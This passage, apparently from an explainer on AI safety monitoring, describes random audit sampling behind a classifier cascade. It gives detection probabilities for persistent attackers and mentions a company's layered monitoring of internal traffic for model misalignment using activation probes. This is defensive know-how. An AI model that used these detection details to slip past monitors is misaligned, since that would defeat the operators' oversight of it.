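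Audits come too late to stop a single attack, but they can catch persistent attackers. If someone gets 100 harmful exchanges past the cascade, a 1% random sample has a 63% chance of including at least one of them, and with 300 exchanges the chance is 95%. The operator can then review the account's whole history, close the account, and add the disguise that worked to the training data. Sampling exchanges at random is safe, unlike choosing at random between two blocking thresholds, because the sender never learns whether an exchange was sampled and gains nothing by trying again.

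The practice extends beyond misuse by customers. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes how the company monitors its internal traffic in layers, starting with activation probes and including audits of current traffic.
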